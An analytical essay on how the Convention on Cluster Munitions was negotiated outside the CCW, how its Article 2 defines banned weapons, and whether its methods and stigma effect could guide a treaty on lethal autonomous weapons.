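# The Convention on Cluster Munitions as a Precedent for an Autonomous Weapons Treaty

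## How did states ban cluster munitions without the major military powers?

The Convention on Cluster Munitions is a 2008 treaty that bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions, which are bombs, shells and rockets that open and scatter smaller explosives over an area. Norway led the negotiations outside the United Nations framework that normally deals with such weapons, and the United States, Russia and China did not take part. Campaigners now cite the treaty as their model for a binding ban on autonomous weapons (diplomats say "lethal autonomous weapons systems"), which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. States have discussed these weapons within the UN framework since 2014, at first informally and since 2017 in a formal group of experts. Every decision there requires consensus, and the countries that have the technology,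 including the United States and Russia, are reluctant to accept binding limits. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the talks ended in November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument over two more years.

### The weapon and the forum

A cluster munition, dropped from an aircraft or fired by artillery or a rocket launcher, releases dozens or hundreds of submunitions, or bomblets. Corsi (2009), in *Towards Peace Through Legal Innovation*, compares the ground they cover to a football field. Riordan, a New Zealand military lawyer, explains the weapon's military appeal in *Convention on Cluster Munitions* with the example of an airstrip. One large bomb leaves one crater, which the enemy can quickly fill, while a cluster attack may leave hundreds and take days to repair. But Riordan adds that armies have seldom reserved the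 weapon for such jobs and have used it against every sort of target, often with civilians nearby. Some bomblets also fail to explode, and lie in fields, in trees and on roofs for years until someone disturbs them.

Norway bypassed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that now has 128 parties. The main treaty sets general terms, and its parties add protocols on particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a new protocol, or even the mandate to start negotiating one. By Corsi's account, the United States, Russia, Israel, Pakistan, India and China all opposed new rules on cluster munitions. In 2003 the parties adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war, which covers clearing up after a conflict but does not limit the use of cluster munitions.

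States had bypassed the CCW once before. In 1997 a coalition of governments and campaigners concluded the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel landmines, through separate talks known as the Ottawa Process.

### Lebanon, and the break with Geneva

The war of July and August 2006 between Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, changed the politics of cluster munitions. Israel fired up to 4 million bomblets into Lebanon, by Riordan's figure, and Hezbollah fired a smaller number into northern Israel. Israel used them heavily in the last days before the ceasefire of 14 August, when civilians were about to return for the harvest.

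*Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history for the UN's disarmament research institute, gives figures collected by UN clearance staff in the port of Tyre. The staff at first feared there were a million unexploded submunitions, and estimated the number in the hundreds of thousands. More than 35 square kilometres needed clearing. Submunitions killed or injured 57 people in the first month after the ceasefire. Clearance teams had destroyed more than 144,000 submunitions by April 2007. By September 2008, submunitions had caused 215 civilian casualties, including 20 deaths.

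In September 2006, Chris Clark, who ran the UN centre in Tyre, showed CCW delegates in Geneva pictures of bomblets in village centres and homes. The Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups founded in 2003, had organised the event. Clark later called it the starting point for taking the issue out of the CCW, which slightly overstates its role. Norway's governing parties had pledged international action on the weapon in October 2005, before the war in Lebanon, so the war mainly added momentum to an existing idea.

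At the CCW's Third Review Conference in November 2006, 26 states backed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, according to The Monitor's *How is the Convention on Cluster Munitions related to the negotiations*, but the proposal failed. The conference instead agreed to hold one more meeting of experts on how existing law applied, under a text that British diplomats had worked out with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. At the closing session on 17 November, Norway announced that it would hold its own conference in Oslo to start work on a ban. The head of the American delegation replied that going outside the framework was "not healthy for the CCW".

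Stephen Mull, a State Department official, later defended American opposition to the plan by arguing that a treaty could not reduce the harm to civilians unless all the major producers and users agreed to it. Supporters of the ban hoped to stigmatize cluster munitions, that is, to discredit them so thoroughly that anyone who used, made or financed them, including those not bound by any treaty, would suffer politically or commercially. They believed the Mine Ban Treaty had already done this to landmines.

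### From Oslo to Dublin

The Oslo Process ran from February 2007 to December 2008. The dates and numbers in the table come from Riordan and Borrie, though accounts of attendance differ by a state or two.

| Conference | Dates | States attending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 22–23 February 2007 | 49 | 46 states commit themselves to a treaty by the end of 2008 |
| Lima | 23–25 May 2007 | 67 | Discussion of a first draft |
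| Vienna | 5–7 December 2007 | 138 | Discussion of a revised draft |
| Wellington | 18–22 February 2008 | 122 | 82 states endorse the draft as the basis for negotiation |
| Dublin | 19–30 May 2008 | 107 | Adoption of the Convention |
| Oslo | 3–4 December 2008 | n/a | 94 states sign |

A state that signs a treaty is only a signatory until it ratifies, when it becomes a state party and accepts the treaty's obligations in full. A state that the treaty does not bind is a non-party. The Convention entered into force on 1 August 2010, six months after the thirtieth ratification.

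The Oslo Declaration of February 2007 set the terms for the negotiations that followed. Its 46 signatories promised a binding ban on cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", along with care for survivors and clearance of contaminated land. The declaration deliberately left open which weapons that phrase covered. Norway's invitation had referred to "those" cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm, but the declaration dropped the word "those", which left room for the view that all cluster munitions cause such harm. The change worried British diplomats, but Britain still joined, as did France and Germany. Of the states attending, only Japan, Poland and Romania did not.

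States then split into two camps. The "like-minded", mostly military allies of the United States, wanted exemptions for weapons they owned, a transition period in which they could keep using banned ones, and legal protection for operations alongside American forces. The "teetotallers", as diplomats nicknamed them, were a large group of mainly developing countries, many with unexploded bomblets on their land, that wanted no exemptions.

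### What made the process work

Only states that had subscribed to the declaration agreed at Wellington, which committed them to the goal of a ban, could take part in the Dublin negotiations. Other states could only observe, so a government that rejected the goal could not use a seat in the negotiations to obstruct it.

According to Nonproliferation eLearning's *Cluster Munitions*, the commitment also shifted the burden of proof. Once states had agreed that the weapon caused unacceptable harm, any state that wanted an exemption had to show that its own model did not. The test case was the M85, a bomblet with a self-destruct device, whose defenders claimed that only 1 or 2 per cent failed to explode. At Vienna, Norwegian defence researchers, the charity Norwegian People's Aid and a British bomb disposal expert presented evidence from Lebanon that put the failure rate close to 10 per cent.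 This lastingly weakened the case for exempting weapons on grounds of reliability, and the final text exempts only a narrow group of sensor-guided munitions.

Corsi gives much of the credit to the fixed deadline. The contrast with the CCW talks in Geneva supports this. In January 2008, four months before the Oslo Process finished its treaty, CCW experts produced a one-page draft definition of a cluster munition. It contained 40 square brackets, which diplomats put around disputed wording. In *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, Borrie (2008) counted more than 50 possible ways to read the draft.

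The Dublin rules of procedure also left open the possibility of a vote, although Rule 36 required the conference to make its "best endeavours" to reach general agreement. The organisers' draft had the status of "basic proposal", and on one interpretation amending it would have required a two-thirds majority, which the like-minded states feared. The conference adopted the Convention by acclamation, so the rule's effect came from the threat of a vote. Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, the Irish diplomat who presided, told delegates that he hoped for consensus but that they would adopt a convention by the end of the following week in any case. One state's objection can block agreement in the CCW, but in Dublin it would mainly have left that state outside the treaty.

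A core group of seven (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru) kept control of the draft. They were all determined to run the process, though they disagreed on some points. Norway, for instance, wanted to exempt some sensor-guided weapons, while Austria was moving towards no exemptions. At Wellington, the like-minded states pushed hard to get their proposals into the text at once, a confrontational strategy that the British called "shock and recover". Don MacKay, the New Zealand chair, refused and collected the proposals in a separate compendium. A delegation led by Lebanon, on behalf of about 30 developing and affected countries, had urged him to hold firm.

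Campaigners and survivors attended the negotiations throughout, which was new; survivors had been almost entirely absent from the CCW's talks on the weapon. In Oslo, Branislav Kapetanović, a former Serbian army deminer, described how an American-made bomblet had exploded as he was clearing it in 2000. Surgeons amputated his hands and feet to save his life. The Coalition's specialists questioned governments on the technical claims behind each exemption, so effectively that some of the like-minded states asked Ireland to keep campaigners out of the informal talks in Dublin. MacKay, who ran the Dublin talks on the definition, kept those talks open to campaigners. Some delegates complained in private that the campaigners' methods were "emotional blackmail", and Canada's chief negotiator protested in public at the way campaigners had vilified his country.

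Much of this account relies on Borrie's book. He followed the talks as a UN researcher, and Norway paid for the book. He discloses both facts, draws on more than 90 interviews, and reports the British complaints at length. Still, he sympathizes with the ban, and his involvement and sympathies may have influenced his explanation of why the process succeeded.

### How Britain changed its mind

Britain is the best test of whether the process could change a reluctant state's policy. It had used cluster munitions in Kosovo and Iraq and still held stocks, and at the CCW conference in November 2006 it had put together the deal that prevented negotiations there. But the government was already divided. On the eve of the conference, Hilary Benn, the international development minister, had questioned the British position in a letter to cabinet colleagues that leaked to *The Times*.

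Britain went to Oslo partly because staying away seemed worse and attending offered some influence. The foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, wrote to her Norwegian counterpart that London did not want a parallel track to the CCW, underlining "not" and "parallel", but the Oslo process became one. On the last morning in Oslo, three ministries in London were still arguing over whether to join the declaration, with Benn pressing to do so, before the British delegation accepted it.

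By the Dublin conference, Britain had little hope of keeping the M85, but the British delegation fought to keep the M73, a submunition for rockets fired by Apache helicopters. Pressure at home grew quickly. On 19 May 2008, the conference's opening day, several retired generals called in *The Times* for Britain to give up its remaining stocks. Two days later, Prime Minister Gordon Brown's office said he had asked the defence ministry to assess them. On 27 May, *The Guardian* reported that the government was preparing to scrap the whole arsenal, and the next day Brown announced support for a ban on all cluster bombs, "including those currently in service by the UK".

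Nonproliferation eLearning attributes the reversal, and similar ones by other reluctant states, to rhetorical entrapment, meaning that once they had publicly accepted the humanitarian goal, they could not keep defending their own stocks without contradicting themselves. That explains why Britain stayed in the process better than it explains why Brown moved in the last 48 hours. Borrie's day-by-day account helps explain the timing. By then the Irish knew there would be a treaty with or without Britain, the British press was covering the story heavily, and the question that mattered most to the alliance with Washington was nearly settled.

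### American pressure and Article 21

The United States never attended the negotiations, but it influenced the text through its allies. It was concerned about interoperability, the ability of allied forces to operate together. The draft forbade a state party to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty bans. In late 2007, American embassies circulated a paper to NATO governments warning that such a clause would make criminals of allied personnel who took part in joint planning, training, logistics and combat. During the Dublin conference, Mull told reporters that American warships, most of which carry cluster munitions, would no longer be able to join disaster relief with countries that ratified the treaty. Borrie reports that this claim puzzled even officials from NATO countries.

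The allies made the case more carefully. In a paper for the Wellington conference, Australia and 11 other states argued that landmines had been easier for coalitions to handle, because a staff officer could stay out of the few decisions that involved them. Cluster munitions, however, were a standard part of the American arsenal, and a soldier under fire who called for air support could ask for an effect on the target but could not choose the bomb. Norway, itself a NATO member, was not persuaded. Its lawyers pointed out that allies already fought together under different treaties, since the United States had not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and that commanders solved most of these problems in practice.

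The hardest issue to negotiate was military bases. Britain was legally responsible for American bases on its territory, such as Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, where the United States probably stored cluster munitions. It therefore wanted the treaty to expressly allow parties to "host" non-parties that engaged in banned activities. Many delegations saw this as a loophole, and on 27 May Britain accepted a version without the word "host".

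The resulting Article 21 says that states parties and their personnel "may engage in military cooperation and operations" with non-parties that might use the weapon. In return, states parties must tell those allies what the convention requires of its members, do their best to discourage use, and encourage them to join. The Cluster Munition Coalition criticised the article sharply. On the final day of negotiations, it asked O'Ceallaigh to state more clearly that the ban on assistance still applied. Canada refused any further change, and O'Ceallaigh, who feared that the whole agreement would collapse, rejected the coalition's request.

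Riordan, who had chaired the Wellington consultations on the subject, defends the compromise. He argues that states that depend on an ally's firepower can seldom choose its weapons, and that they do not breach the treaty when they lack that control. The article also does not let a party ask an ally to do what the party may not do itself. This reading is sensible, but it depends on states applying the treaty in good faith, and it leaves the bases without an express rule. The article did clearly remove the main reason for US allies to stay out of the treaty.

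### The rival talks

Norway's initiative also prompted the CCW to act, which its critics had not predicted. In June 2007, four months after the Oslo conference, the United States said that it would support CCW negotiations on cluster munitions, though not a ban. That November the CCW gave a Group of Governmental Experts, the type of body that now discusses autonomous weapons, a mandate to "negotiate a proposal" in 2008. This helped the like-minded states by keeping the Americans engaged and providing an alternative forum if the Oslo text turned out too strict. It also posed a risk to the core group, because a weaker agreement in Geneva could have drawn away support or fixed a looser definition before the Dublin conference.

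Russia told the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that it saw no need for new rules, and the experts met five times in 2008 without agreement. The United States and a few other states outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions kept trying for a CCW protocol that would regulate only some cluster munitions. By then, The Monitor notes, about two-thirds of the CCW's members had accepted the stricter standard. The CCW's consensus rule, which had once protected the major powers from a ban, now let the ban's supporters block a weaker text. The effort collapsed at the Fourth Review Conference in November 2011, leaving the Convention on Cluster Munitions as the only international treaty devoted to the weapon.

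## How did the treaty define what it bans, and could autonomous weapons be defined the same way?

The Oslo Declaration's phrase "unacceptable harm to civilians" could have led to a ban on all cluster munitions or only on the old and unreliable models, depending on whether negotiators thought the whole class caused such harm. Several governments had already acted on the narrower view. Hulme (2009), in *The 2008 Cluster Munitions Convention*, notes that in 2001 the United States set a reliability standard of 99 per cent for submunitions produced from 2005, though it kept its older ones. In 2007 Britain gave up two types because they had no self-destruct mechanism.

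### The answer in Article 2

The final text combines a very broad definition with a very narrow way out of it. Under Article 2(2) of the Convention, a cluster munition is any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that weigh less than 20 kg each. Age and reliability make no difference. The article then lists what the term does not cover. Some of the list was uncontroversial, such as munitions that release flares, smoke or chaff. The disputed part, Article 2(2)(c), leaves out a munition that passes all of these tests:

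1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism, a backup to the main fuze that destroys the submunition automatically.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which disables the submunition for good by using up a part it needs, such as a battery.

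The clause also states its purpose: to avoid "indiscriminate area effects" and the dangers of unexploded submunitions. Docherty (2009), in *Breaking New Ground*, matches the tests to these two harms. The limits on number and weight and the single-target rule reduce the area an attack covers, and the two electronic features reduce the danger from duds. The minimum weight also stops manufacturers from shrinking submunitions to pack in more of them.

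Docherty, a Harvard lawyer who lobbied governments during the negotiations, stresses that the treaty contains no exemptions. A weapon that passes the five tests is legally not a cluster munition, so the ban does not cover it. Abramson (2008), in *Will Oslo be the Next Ottawa?*, calls the clause containing these tests a concession that partly reflects the American preference for better technology over a ban. Both descriptions are fair, because the drafters excluded these weapons through the definition instead of adding exceptions to the ban.

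### Three weapons put to the test

The SMArt 155 is a German artillery shell that releases two submunitions above the target area. Each one scans the ground with its own sensors as it descends and fires a penetrator at any vehicle it detects. Docherty and Abramson both conclude that the shell falls outside the ban. Hulme was less certain, and expected a review conference to have to settle whether the shell, which Britain had ordered in November 2007, met all five requirements. Docherty finds only two similar weapons that fall outside the definition, the French and Swedish BONUS and the discontinued American SADARM, which also carry two submunitions each.

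The CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an American bomb, works on the same principle on a larger scale. It releases ten canisters, each of which throws out four warheads with sensors, 40 in all. The bomb fails the first test whether one counts canisters or warheads, and failing one test is enough to ban it. The drafters therefore did not treat good sensors as sufficient. A bomb that can strike dozens of vehicles at once covers a wide area even when every warhead works.

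A shell filled with M85 bomblets is the easiest case to classify as banned. Human Rights Watch describes two Israeli-made 155 mm shells, one with 49 bomblets and the other with 63, but the treaty allows at most nine. The bomblets also can't meet the weight requirement, because 49 submunitions of 4 kg would weigh 196 kg and a complete 155 mm shell weighs only about 45 kg. The M85 doesn't detect targets either; it simply explodes on impact. The newer version has a self-destruct device, but that doesn't make up for failing the other requirements.

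### Why a failure rate would not do

That self-destruct device had been the basis for a different proposed treaty that would have banned only submunitions above a certain failure rate. Slightly more than 1 per cent of M85s failed in Norwegian trials in 2006, and the British government put the rate at 2.3 per cent.

*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) was the source of the combat failure rate of about 10 per cent that negotiators heard at Vienna. Hulme gives a range of 5 to 10 per cent. The *M85* figure should be treated with some caution because Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study, was campaigning against the weapon, but even the bottom of Hulme's range is more than twice the British figure.

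The gap between trials and combat made any numerical threshold unreliable, because a state could certify a weapon in good faith and still leave ten times as many duds as it expected. The way testers count duds added to the problem. Norwegian People's Aid's *Dangerous dud rate* gives the example of a trial in which 350 of 5,000 bomblets fail to explode, a failure rate of 7 per cent. If only 35 of the 350 are armed, a government that counts only "dangerous" duds can report 0.7 per cent and meet a 1 per cent standard. The other 315 still contain explosive and have to be cleared.

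Campaigners also argued that the percentage was the wrong thing to measure. British forces fired about 100,000 M85s at Basra in 2003, according to Norwegian People's Aid, so a 1 per cent failure rate would have left about 1,000 duds from that type in that city alone. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re Release* estimates that the same rate across all the cluster munitions used in southern Lebanon in 2006 would have left roughly 40,000. This was probably the stronger argument, since it holds even if the manufacturers' figures are right. A low failure rate also does not protect civilians from bomblets that explode as intended.

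The five tests avoid these problems because an inspector can check most of them by counting, weighing or looking inside the weapon. The limit of nine submunitions also means that one shell can leave at most nine duds, even if every safety feature fails.

### Munitions that find their own targets

Under the third test, a submunition must detect and engage a target object by itself to stay outside the ban, so the treaty favours weapons that find their own targets over weapons that scatter blindly. In a 2007 report, FFI, Norway's defence research establishment, judged that such sensor-fuzed warheads, combined with ordinary shells, were clearly better than cluster weapons against armoured units, although very expensive.

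Once fired, a SMArt 155 submunition selects and engages a vehicle without anyone confirming the choice. By the usual description, it is an autonomous weapon, though it searches a small area for a very short time. In 2008 its sensors were considered an advantage, because the alternative was to saturate the whole area with bomblets. The treaty requires that the submunition be designed to engage a single target, but it sets no standard for how well the sensors must distinguish a tank from a bus.

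Campaigners can therefore cite Article 2 as a precedent for strict drafting, but not for banning machines because they choose targets. A ban on every autonomous weapon would cover munitions that the Convention deliberately excluded from its ban. Germany and France, both parties to the Convention, helped to develop such munitions.

### Defining a function

Docherty expected future treaties to copy the method of Article 2, with its specific and cumulative technical tests. That method is difficult to apply to autonomous weapons. Anyone with access to a cluster munition can open it and count the submunitions, but autonomy is a function that depends largely on software. A drone that needs an operator to pick its target today may be able to attack without one after a software update, with the same airframe, camera and warhead.

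States have nevertheless agreed on a description, in a report that the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

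Almost every part of this wording leaves room for argument. An earlier draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), required the weapons and components to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari explains in EJIL: Talk! that this phrase excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a second system may confirm it and a third may fire, and the roles can change from one attack to the next. Sari concludes that it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old.

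In den Bosch also put several interpretations on record on the last day, according to a United Nations transcript. The characterization depends on what a system can do, not on its main function or intended purpose. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but did not adopt them. Basing the characterization on capability stops a manufacturer from escaping the rules by relabeling a system, but it also brings in considerably more systems. Read literally, the characterization covers a drone that has an autonomous mode even if its operators never switch that mode on.

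He also distinguished between targets that people have chosen and targets that they have only described. If the people planning an attack pick out a particular enemy formation, that formation is a "specific group of targets". If they specify a class of targets and the system decides which objects in that class to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. A SMArt 155 shell fired at a tank column that an observer has identified seems to be attacking a specific group of targets, but the same shell fired at a wood where tanks may be hiding seems to count as autonomous. Because the shell is identical in both cases, no test modelled on Article 2 could distinguish them.

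The chair called paragraph 25 a "working characterization", and states accepted it as such. Turkey, which opposes a binding treaty, joined the consensus on the understanding that the paragraph was descriptive and did not prejudge later definitions. States agree more easily on wording that does not bind them, and they would scrutinize the same phrases much more closely in a treaty.

### Prohibit some, restrict the rest

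A treaty on autonomous weapons may not need its definition to determine what is banned, as Article 2 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions does. That convention bans whatever meets its definition, so every government with a weapon to protect fought over the wording. Under the two-tier approach, the definition only settles which weapons the treaty covers, and separate rules prohibit some of them and restrict the use of the others.

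The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, favours this structure. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says the characterization in paragraph 25 of the July draft of the experts' report is workable. It endorses the draft's rules on human judgement and control, and its ban on using autonomous weapons when their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. But it finds the draft too weak without two additions.

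One addition would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Its proposed text covers any system triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the phrase weapons treaties use to define a mine. The other addition would restrict all remaining autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This avoids the problem of targets like a civilian bus that has carried troops, which can be lawful to attack for a time but may be back in civilian use when the weapon strikes. Under these rules, a SMArt 155 used against armour would probably stay lawful, as it did under the 2008 convention.

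Natalie Nunn, a legal consultant, supports rules of this kind in Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026). She argues that rules hold up better when they address what a weapon does than when they name a category. Her main evidence is the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, which covers only munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people. States have argued ever since about munitions that burn people but officially have another purpose. This is a good example, but her favourite precedent, the protocol on blinding lasers, also depends on design. It bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Wording based on purpose can evidently work when few armies want the weapon.

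### Does the line have to come first?

Opponents of a treaty can argue that no clear line separates autonomous weapons from the many systems that already automate part of an attack, and that states should not negotiate a ban on something they cannot define. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) still listed the definition among the main disagreements less than a year before the experts adopted their report.

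Supporters can reply that the Oslo Process also settled its definition last, in Dublin, 15 months after its founding declaration. The experts in Geneva worked in much the same way. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists new suggestions from the chair on paragraph 25 dated 31 August 2026, four days before the group adopted the paragraph.

The reply answers the claim that talks cannot begin without a definition, but it is less convincing as a forecast of their outcome. In Dublin, delegates disagreed about which cluster munitions to ban, but they knew what the objects were and could bargain over the number of submunitions, their weight and their fuzes. Delegates negotiating a requirement for human judgement and control would have no such features to bargain over. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people comes closest to an Article 2 test, because it depends on what a weapon's sensors and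 software are set to look for. But an engineer can change those settings without altering the hardware, whereas the 49 bomblets in a shell are part of the hardware.

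## Did the ban restrain states that never joined?

The governments that adopted the Convention in Dublin knew that the main producers and users would stay outside it, and relied on stigmatization to reach them. They expected governments to condemn any use of the weapon, and parties to press their allies to give it up, as Article 21 requires. National laws would bar banks and pension funds from investing in manufacturers, and companies with other products to sell would stop making the weapon. The British campaign group Article 36 reviewed the treaty's first five years in force in *Preventing human suffering from cluster bombs* and had "little doubt" that the treaty had made use "much less likely".

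The parties have kept to the treaty almost completely, but its effect on other states is hard to test, because nobody knows how often their armies would have used cluster munitions without it. Advocates have read the evidence generously. Human Rights Watch (2015) took the strong reaction to new use as a sign that the stigma was growing. Condemnation is evidence that other governments object, but not that users are holding back. A better test is whether non-parties held back when doing so put them at a military disadvantage. Some non-parties held back for years while they were at peace or fighting smaller wars, but there is little sign that the stigma restrained any army in a major war.

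### Compliance by the parties

The 2026 edition of *Cluster Munition Monitor*, the Cluster Munition Coalition's annual survey, lists 112 states parties and 12 signatories that have not ratified, according to a summary by Mines Action Canada (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) counts all 124 as "members". The survey found no confirmed case of a party using, producing or transferring cluster munitions since joining. Forty-two parties have destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions.

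Giving up cluster munitions was a real sacrifice for reluctant states like Britain, but the other 70 or so parties had no declared stocks. No party has yet had to fight a war on the scale of Ukraine's, so the treaty is untested in the conditions where compliance would be hardest.

In one unresolved case, someone used cluster munitions in May 2026 in northern Mali, which is a party to the convention. Mine Action Review, which monitors clearance, thinks Africa Corps, a Russian force that supports the Malian army, may have supplied them. If the army or its Russian partners fired them, Mali would be responsible for the first known use by a party.

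The convention also has less dramatic weaknesses. According to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the survey's findings, only about half the parties regularly file the annual reports that the treaty requires. Only Nigeria, South Sudan and Vanuatu have joined since 2023.

### Restraint in peacetime

The United States offers the best evidence that the treaty influenced a non-party. In June 2008, three weeks after the Dublin conference, Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy that barred American forces, after 2018, from using cluster munitions that left more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. An earlier standard, from 2001, had covered only new production, whereas the 2008 policy set an end date for using most of the existing arsenal. The timing suggests that Washington was responding to the ban, although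 it chose the failure-rate approach that the Oslo Process had rejected.

In February 2026 Human Rights Watch wrote that the United States had not used cluster munitions in its own operations since 2009, and credited the "powerful stigma" against them. But for most of that period American forces were fighting insurgents, often in towns, and had few massed formations to attack, so they might have used few cluster munitions anyway.

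Arms sales are a better test, because Saudi Arabia did want the weapon. It was using CBU-105s, American sensor-fuzed bombs that the treaty bans, in Yemen. In May 2016 the Obama administration suspended further transfers. It was still selling the Saudis other bombs, and did not hold back a sale of guided ones until December, so it evidently treated cluster munitions as a special case. American law gave it a reason to. Since the end of 2007 Congress had barred exports of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent, and required buyers of the rest not to use them near civilians. Evidence from Yemen cast doubt on whether either condition was being met.

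Three months later Textron, the American company that made the CBU-105, announced that it would stop production. It cited falling orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales. The Pentagon had not ordered the bomb since 2007, which supports the view that the business was failing anyway. But Textron depended on foreign buyers, and political opposition was making it harder to sell to them, so the stigma partly explains the poor sales.

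The effect of investors is harder to see. Belgium passed the first law against financing cluster munition manufacturers in 2007, and about ten other parties have followed, including Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Norway's sovereign wealth fund had excluded Textron by early 2009, but the company kept making the bomb for seven more years, so losing some shareholders was evidently not enough to make it stop while it still had customers.

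A change of ownership may have helped end cluster munition production in Israel. Elbit Systems, a listed company with foreign shareholders, bought the state-owned manufacturer IMI in 2018, and in 2020 Israel announced that its last known manufacturer had stopped production. Investor pressure works best on companies like Elbit and has much less effect on state arms factories in Russia, China or North Korea, which do not depend on European pension funds.

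The US Army's response to the 2008 policy is hard to explain if cluster munitions had merely become obsolete. The army still wanted to hit wide areas, so to comply with the policy it developed a rocket warhead that sprays metal fragments over the target and leaves no bomblets behind. Guided bombs had, however, taken over some of the tasks of cluster munitions, and Norway's defence researchers had concluded in 2007 that sensor-fuzed warheads were better against armour.

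But in November 2017, a year before the cut-off was due to take effect, the Pentagon dropped it because it did not have enough replacements. Commanders could keep approving the use of older stocks until it did. American restraint had lasted nine years by then, but the policy had not yet required the Pentagon to give up any weapons.

### Restraint in a major war

Neither Russia nor Ukraine is a party to the convention. Russia has used cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and Ukraine has used them too. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Cluster Munition Attack on Kyiv a Potential War Crime* (2026) describes an apparent strike on 5 August 2026 with at least one ballistic missile carrying submunitions. The strike reportedly killed three people at a parcel sorting centre.

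In July 2023 President Joe Biden agreed to send Ukraine American cluster munitions, which the Pentagon had once planned to retire, because Ukraine was running short of ordinary artillery shells. The Pentagon put the cluster munitions' failure rate at no more than 2.35 per cent, which was still above the export limit, so Biden waived the limit. The United States had made at least seven such transfers by October 2024, according to *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved* by Norwegian People's Aid.

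Allied pressure had little effect on the decision. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said that Britain discouraged the use of cluster munitions, which is roughly what Article 21 requires. Frank-Walter Steinmeier, the German president, who had signed the Convention as foreign minister, said that Germany still opposed the weapon but could not block the United States. Germany neither used nor supplied the munitions, but some of the shells then crossed its territory from an American depot there. The treaty does not expressly mention transit, and the 2008 compromise had left no clear rule for foreign bases.

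The stigma did affect how Ukraine argued for cluster munitions. Its defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, promised not to fire the American munitions into cities or into Russia, to record where they landed and to clear them after the war. These promises may have limited the harm, but they also made the transfers easier to defend.

*Cluster Munition Monitor* recorded 1,172 people killed or injured worldwide in 2022, 314 in 2024 and 1,063 in 2025. The 2025 total is the second-highest since the survey began, according to Humanity & Inclusion (2026), a charity that helps to produce it. At least 927 of the 2025 casualties were in Ukraine. Attacks caused 946 of that year's casualties and remnants caused 117. Civilians made up 87 per cent of those whose status was known. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025) notes that all the casualties recorded in 2024 were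 civilians, and 42 per cent were children.

These figures are minimums, since many casualties go unreported, and they are a poor measure of restraint. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) records use by both Russian and Ukrainian forces in 2024, so the lower total for that year does not mean that the armies held back. The number of casualties also depends on whether the submunitions land on a trench or a town, and on whether anyone can reach the site to count the victims.

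### A party leaves

The war also led one member to reconsider its membership. Lithuania, which borders both Russia's Kaliningrad region and Belarus, withdrew from the Convention on 6 March 2025, citing national security and growing regional tension. It was the first state to leave. Under Article 20, a state that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. A government that wants to be free to use cluster munitions against an invader therefore has to leave in peacetime, as Lithuania did.

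Only one of more than 110 parties, Lithuania, has withdrawn from the convention, but its decision shows that even a party can judge the weapon to be worth the political damage. The withdrawal may have had more influence on the Mine Ban Treaty. Later in 2025, Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they would leave that treaty.

### The return of production and trade

American policy moved further from restraint in September 2025, when the Pentagon signed a three-year contract with an Israeli government-owned company for new 155 mm cluster shells. Media accounts valued the contract at $210 million or more. Israel thus resumed the production it had said was over in 2020, and it did so for the United States, whose earlier restraint had been the main evidence that the ban stigmatized cluster munitions. Because a government was buying from a government-owned company,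 investors had no obvious way to stop the deal.

In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the Convention. Only Russia also voted against it, while 138 states, including 25 non-parties, voted in favour. A vote in favour predicts little about a state's conduct, though. Thailand, a non-party, voted for the resolution in 2021, as Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Thailand Cluster Munition Ban Policy* records, but used cluster munitions against Cambodia in 2025.

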